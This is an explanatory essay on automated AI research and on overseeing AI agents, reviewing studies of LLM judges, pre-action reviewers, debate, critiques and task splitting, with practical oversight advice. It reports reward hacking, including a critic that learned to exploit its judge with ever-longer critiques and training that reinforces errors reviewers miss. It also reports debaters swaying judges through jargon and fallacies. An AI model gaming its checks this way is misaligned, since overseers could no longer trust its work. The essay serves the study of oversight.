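Automated experiments make that comparison much easier. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes the code for an idea, runs the experiment and uses the result to guide the next round of ideas. One task was to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Within ten rounds, the search cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. On another task, training a model to solve mathematics problems, it found a method that reached 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 48.0 percent for the standard method.

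Each experiment took little enough compute that the researchers could test every idea, so nobody needed to predict which ones would work. But most of the models soon stopped finding better ideas as the search grew. When the researchers trained a model on the experimental results, its average idea improved but its best ideas didn't, because it settled on simple changes that reliably worked. The 2024 study had found a similar lack of variety. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas its system generated on a topic were distinct.

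### Whether judgment limits automated research

Researchers disagree about what will happen when agents can do nearly all the specified work. Some expect progress to be held back by the choice of problems, because choices are slow to check, which makes the skill hard to train. Others expect cheap experiments, small-scale trials and very many attempts to replace judgment.

The present acceleration is compatible with both views. Suppose judgment takes a fifth of researchers' time and stays at human speed while everything else becomes m times as fast. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

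1 / (0.2 + 0.8/m)

If judgment takes a fifth of research time and doesn't speed up, the other work must become about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall speed. Making the other work ten times as fast would make research about 3.6 times as fast overall, and the overall speedup can never exceed 5 times. A lab could therefore see progress double well before judgment became the main limit. OpenAI also pointed out in its September report that the work hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

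The case for replacing judgment is that the fraction need not stay at one fifth. A lab that can test 100 ideas for the cost of a meeting doesn't need to discuss which one to try. Wen and colleagues also found that a model can learn from past experiments which ideas to test first.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates two skills that people often combine under the name "research taste". "Transfer" is how much of an improvement in a small experiment remains at full scale. "Validity" is how well the measured improvement matches what the lab really wants, such as a model that is more useful in practice. A lab learns about transfer each time it scales up a result, so AI can practise this skill. Validity is harder to learn because the evidence comes from real use, and a model may raise its score by exploiting the measure.

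More attempts can't easily make up for a poor measure. As in best-of-N selection, a weak correlation between score and true value wastes most of the search. With bell curves, the expected gains in true value, in standard deviations, are:

| Ideas tested | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 2.92 |

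Doubling a correlation of 0.3 helps almost as much as testing a hundred times as many ideas. If small trials correlate 0.8 with full-scale scores, and those scores correlate 0.5 with real usefulness, the overall correlation is about 0.4. Even if small trials predicted full-scale scores perfectly, it would rise only to 0.5. The argument from small trials is therefore strong for goals that a lab can measure well, such as faster training, and much weaker for goals such as good advice.

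Compute also limits how many attempts labs can make. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power used for those models fell by 59.2 percent in a week, but other training work took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. OpenAI evidently had useful experiments that it had lacked the chips to run. As long as labs can't run every experiment they would like to, somebody has to choose which ones to run.

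METR, however, found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as support for short timelines but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Judgment might start to matter only after more of the other work is automated, so its absence from today's bottlenecks is limited evidence that it won't become one later.

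### What each side predicts for 2027

The two views lead to different forecasts of when AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. ronbodkin estimated this date by adapting a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group assumes that research taste improves by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve at that rate, the adapted model predicts June 2027, close to the group's own median of July 2027. If validity improves by only 0.5 standard deviations a year, it predicts February 2029.

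The 20-month difference comes entirely from that one rate, which nobody has measured. METR's verbal ratings and the experiments on research ideas show that judgment can improve, but they aren't enough to choose between 0.5 and 3.

If AI can replace human judgment, it should be choosing much of the research at leading labs by the second half of 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead internal research by the middle of that year, and that this research will plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of it. Planning would then no longer be only a minimal share of agents' work, and experts would rate AI-chosen projects as highly after they were carried out as before.

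If judgment lags, success on specified tasks should keep rising through 2027 while people still choose the projects. Researchers would spend more of their time deciding which results to believe, and benchmark scores would improve faster than performance in real use. OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 falls between the two forecasts.

Labs could test this directly by collecting project proposals from experienced researchers and from agents, choosing some of each at random, and giving every project the same compute and the same agents to carry it out. Varying how many tokens the agents spend on each proposal would show whether more thinking leads to better choices. The projects would need to run at full scale, and people who don't know who proposed them would need to judge the results in actual use. If the agents' proposals matched the researchers' only on benchmark scores,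 the likely problem would be validity.

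## Overseeing agents whose work cannot be checked automatically

If agents start choosing research projects or writing a city's policy memos, someone has to decide how far to trust them. One argument for caution has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents improve fastest at work that a program or a quick test can check.
2. The people who oversee them rely on the same checks to find mistakes.
3. When agents succeed at work that people can check, people also hand them work that nobody can grade well.
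4. Agents will therefore do more and more open-ended work whose mistakes nobody notices.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They criticise a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. Much of that work has no clear criteria, and people make consistent mistakes when judging it. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small test model reveals about a much larger one.

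Agents can cause harm without intending it, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people don't expect, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Physicists have corrected many errors because later experiments exposed them, but a lab that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

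### How well the premises hold

Agents are worse at open-ended work, but it's less clear that they improve at it more slowly, since they improved very quickly on freelance projects judged by people. The evidence is stronger that extra inference compute helps less with open-ended work. Hacking scores kept rising at budgets far beyond those at which scores for medical answers levelled off, although noisy grading of the medical answers weakens that comparison.

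Overseers can read an agent's work as well as run automatic checks, but they find fewer mistakes by reading than people think. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong with no visible sign. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

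AI reviewers have similar trouble. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave frontier models pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which proposal came first. They favoured specific, conventional design features even when those features contained the flaw. Real proposals are harder to judge, because they can have several weaknesses and come without a sound copy for comparison.

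Reviewers also run out of time. Martin Monperrus points out that a developer writes a few hundred careful lines of code a day, while a model generates that much in seconds. Human reviewers who can't keep up approve work they haven't examined, so Monperrus concludes that AI must do the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that AI checking can create false confidence. If the checker and the producer share weaknesses, more work gets checked, but more errors also get through.

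None of these studies tests whether success on checkable work makes people trust agents too much on work that can't be checked. Organisations have more control over this than over the argument's other premises, since they can refuse to treat an agent's good coding record as evidence that its policy advice is sound.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

An overseer weaker than the agent could still check its work if judging an answer were much easier than producing it. One general reason to expect this is that anyone who can recognise a good answer could in principle produce one by generating candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that the difference between the two tasks is therefore the work of searching. In creative work the judge is only approximate, so selecting answers this way raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee a correct result.

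*The Future of Facts* (2026) describes three forms of the gap between recognising something and producing it. People recognise names they can't recall, check solutions they couldn't have found, and appreciate Shakespeare though they can't write like him. Language models can likewise rate a stronger model's writing above their own even when they can't match it.

In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same share for both, so the result shows only that each model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

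Checking work can be harder than producing it when the producer may want to fool the judge. A programmer who wants to write a secure program can keep it simple, but a reviewer of someone else's program has to rule out every security hole, because an attacker needs to hide only one. Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes, but a person who sees only the product may be unable to tell whether it has exactly two prime factors. The same problem can arise without a human attacker, because training that rewards approval can reinforce whatever gets past the judge.

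One response to work that is too hard to check is to reject it and ask for evidence. For example, the prime factors of a large number can be hard to find, but whoever multiplied the primes can supply them, and the overseer can then check them in moments by multiplying. The overseer can also have another AI system look for flaws, since a security hole is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out.

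Critics answer that confirming and fixing every reported flaw doesn't show that none remain. People may also be unable to recognise some flaws, even with help. They would rarely learn of such flaws, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none exist.

Both sides can be right, because confirming a particular flaw is a different task from showing that there are none. Critics can help only with flaws that somebody can confirm. If a critic alleges that the council's memo counts some revenue twice, an accountant can settle the matter in an hour, but nobody can settle whether the traffic forecast is too optimistic until the charge is in force.

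### More passes and more judges

The simplest way to improve an AI review is to repeat it. Repetition reduces noise but leaves consistent errors in place, as Buvanesh and colleagues found when models ranked their own answers. Repeating a review therefore helps more when its errors are mostly random.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how consistently LLM judges decide by running 50 trials per question. It estimates that random variation alone produces about 14 wrong outcomes in a single pass over 100 comparisons, and about 5 when each outcome is decided by a majority vote of 11 passes.

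Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated votes barely helped a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, judge comparisons designed to mislead. It was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. The Qwen3 models' errors were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 across repeated votes, so five votes provided little more information than one.

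Different judges make more varied errors, but fewer than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the judges are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. Since the formula levels off at 1/ρ, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth fewer than five. Changing the model family or the prompt did not eliminate the shared errors.

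*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes when they judged how sentences relate to each other. Other measures comparing the panel with the spread of human answers gave values from 2.3 to 6.5. Panels of five or seven became more diverse and slightly more accurate when one or two strong but redundant models were replaced with weaker ones that made different errors.

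A few passes are therefore worth buying. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), going beyond three judges brought little further benefit.

### Reviewing actions before an agent takes them

An agent that issues refunds can do damage before anyone inspects the result, so some systems have an AI reviewer approve its actions in advance. Reviewing many actions at once costs less per action and seems to give the reviewer more context. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (August 2026), Han, Yan and Zhang tested whether reviewing actions in batches leads to better decisions.

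The researchers started from correct plans in two simulated settings, a shop's customer service and a collection of everyday apps. They made a flawed copy of each plan by replacing one action with a wrong one that the software would still accept. Half of the wrong actions had an incorrect detail, such as exchanging an item for the wrong variant. Another 30 percent did something the customer hadn't requested, and 20 percent affected a different customer.

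Six AI reviewers judged one, two, three, five or eight actions at a time. The wrong action always came last, and the reviewers separately judged the same stretch of the correct plan. They couldn't see the results of the actions under review, because the agent had not yet carried them out. The table shows what share of plans two of the reviewers rejected in the shop, where there were 200 flawed plans and 31 correct ones:

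| Actions reviewed at once | Llama 3.3 70B: flawed | Llama 3.3 70B: correct | Claude Opus 4.8: flawed | Claude Opus 4.8: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

Han and colleagues score reviewers by the share of flawed plans they reject minus the share of correct plans they reject. Counting only the flawed plans would make longer reviews look better. A reviewer that rejects at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Llama's score fell from 0.60 with two actions to 0.04 with eight, and Claude's fell from 0.95 with one action to 0 with eight. In the app setting, Claude's score fell from 0.66 to 0.29. All six reviewers did best with one or two actions in both settings.

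Suppose 50 of 1,000 plans are flawed. At the rates in the table, Claude would stop 49 flawed plans and about 30 correct ones when reviewing one action at a time. With two actions, it would stop all 50 flawed plans and about 184 correct ones. People who keep seeing correct work rejected may override the reviewer or switch it off.

Missing information explains much of the decline. When Llama was given the results that the earlier actions would have produced, it rejected 29 percent of the correct eight-action plans instead of 94 percent, and its score rose from 0.04 to 0.49. In practice, nobody has those results before the agent acts. Short reviews kept their advantage when the reviewers' reasoning was turned on, so extra thinking did not make up for missing information here either.

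The table probably makes long reviews look better than they are, because real mistakes can occur anywhere in a plan. Qwen2.5-14B rejected every eight-action plan whose last action was wrong, but only 24 percent of those whose fourth action was wrong. But Han and colleagues planted all the errors themselves, and 31 correct shop plans are too few to measure small differences. The broad pattern is still strong evidence for letting an agent take a step or two, then looking at the results before reviewing the next step.

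### Critiques written by another model

A critique can make an answer easier to judge, because checking whether a particular flaw is real is easier than checking whether the answer contains any flaw. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The judge didn't have the hidden tests or solutions used to grade its verdicts.

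Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of strong models with weaker judges. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong answers, rose by 14 to 16 points with the main prompts. Judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic had no effect. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the answer much less often once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing two things before relying on a critic, whether it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues did not test the method on work that no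 program can grade.

Critiques can also help during training, when a model has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge maintained its performance much longer when a critic was rewarded for convincing it that an answer was wrong. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent when trained on an answer key.

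The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, so the judge must have rejected many correct answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but leave little room to explain a complicated flaw.

### Debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges them. Researchers hope that a false answer is harder to defend, because the opponent can expose its weaknesses and the judge only has to follow the argument.

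*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims in three turns of up to 100 words each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

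This shows that debate can correct false beliefs, but not that people's verdicts afterwards are reliable. With about a hundred people in each condition, an accuracy of 57.6 percent is not clearly above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3 percent. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy further.

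AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but it lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Group discussion could also favour wrong answers. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time.

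People can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate about which of two suspects had committed a crime in a detective story. In most versions, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading early emphasis. The researchers applied these techniques equally to the side accusing the real culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect. The techniques moved judgments towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points.

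Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect than they found. But training debaters to win would also select for rhetoric that sways judges. If both sides learned it equally well, the effects might cancel out, though the judge would still have to separate the evidence from the rhetoric.

### Splitting work into checkable parts

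People can also divide a task until each part is easy to check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes this a rule. An agent may delegate a part only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise has to divide it further.

The best experiment on splitting is in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025). It used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which careful human raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI system split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each claim and rated the sentence. It did this 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority.

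The AI system was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of ordinary human raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the system was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, and also showing them the evidence the system had found raised it to 91.3 percent. When people saw the system's verdicts and explanations as well, they relied on the system too much. The benefit of seeing the evidence disappeared as the raters gained practice.

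Splitting works well here because a sentence contains a few claims that people can look up one at a time. A longer task may be harder to split. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the parts can lose context they need. Some questions, such as the value judgment in the council's memo, have no checkable parts.

Putting the parts back together can also introduce errors. Suppose ten studies all find that the charge would cut traffic. Each was certain to find this if it is true and had a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is false. If the studies are independent, their combined results are 1,024 times as likely if the charge works as if it doesn't. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the studies share a faulty assumption that would make all ten favourable whether or not the charge works. The ratio then drops to about 10, even if nobody finds a mistake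 in any single study. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for debate and other forms of scalable oversight, because these methods have no good way to combine uncertain judgments that share errors.

### Inference compute and regulation

Overseers also need to know what an agent can do with a lot of inference compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) examines how regulation is affected when capability depends on how much compute people use to run a model. Parts of the EU's AI Act apply to models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, and a California law sets its threshold at 10^26. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might use 10,000 times as much inference compute and perform like one trained with 10^27.

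Ord wants to keep training-compute thresholds because the most capable models will probably still be the ones trained with the most compute. Regulators could add a lower threshold for models built to use large inference budgets, or base thresholds on what models can do in tests with such budgets. The code of practice for the EU's AI law already requires developers to account for inference compute.

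Ord expects extra inference compute to help most on tasks whose answers people can verify objectively, and on tasks with many steps. A model given a lot of it might therefore match a much larger model at hacking but not at judging when to stop.

Large inference budgets could also slow the spread of powerful AI. If each task needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than human workers. That would give researchers time to study them before many businesses use them. If companies instead use large inference budgets to train better models internally, outsiders may not know how capable those models are. Ord therefore argues that companies should disclose their systems' current capabilities and their plans for improving them.

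### What overseers can do now

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight methods in production. Several simpler measures don't depend on those methods.

Developers should test agents at several compute budgets, including the largest that a determined user could afford. Testing only at a small budget can badly understate what an agent can do, as AISI's hacking results showed. If experts see no improvement in an agent's open-ended work at larger budgets, the money is probably better spent on experts or new information.

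Experts should also audit a random sample of the work, including work the agent is confident about. Jain and colleagues' figures imply that the AI system made about 236 mistakes, 125 of them in sentences it rated with high confidence. If people had checked only the doubtful cases, they would have missed more than half of the mistakes.

If experts find no serious error in 60 randomly chosen memos, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the memos contain an error they would notice. But if they notice only half of all serious errors, the true rate could be as high as 10 percent. Overseers can measure what share of errors experts miss by planting known errors in some memos, much as Han and colleagues did with plans.

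When experts can't grade an agent's work well, the agent should record forecasts that people can score later. In a memo on the driving charge, it could predict traffic, bus use and revenue after one month, six months and two years. The council should choose the questions, because the agent could pick easy ones. Early results can't prove that the long-term forecast is right, but a large miss in the first month would be a reason to review the rest of the advice.

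Agents should have less autonomy where mistakes surface late or are hard to undo. The council could let an agent choose the wording of payment reminders, which are easy to test and change. The agent could prepare the options and calculations for the charge itself, but people should make the decision and set a date to review it.
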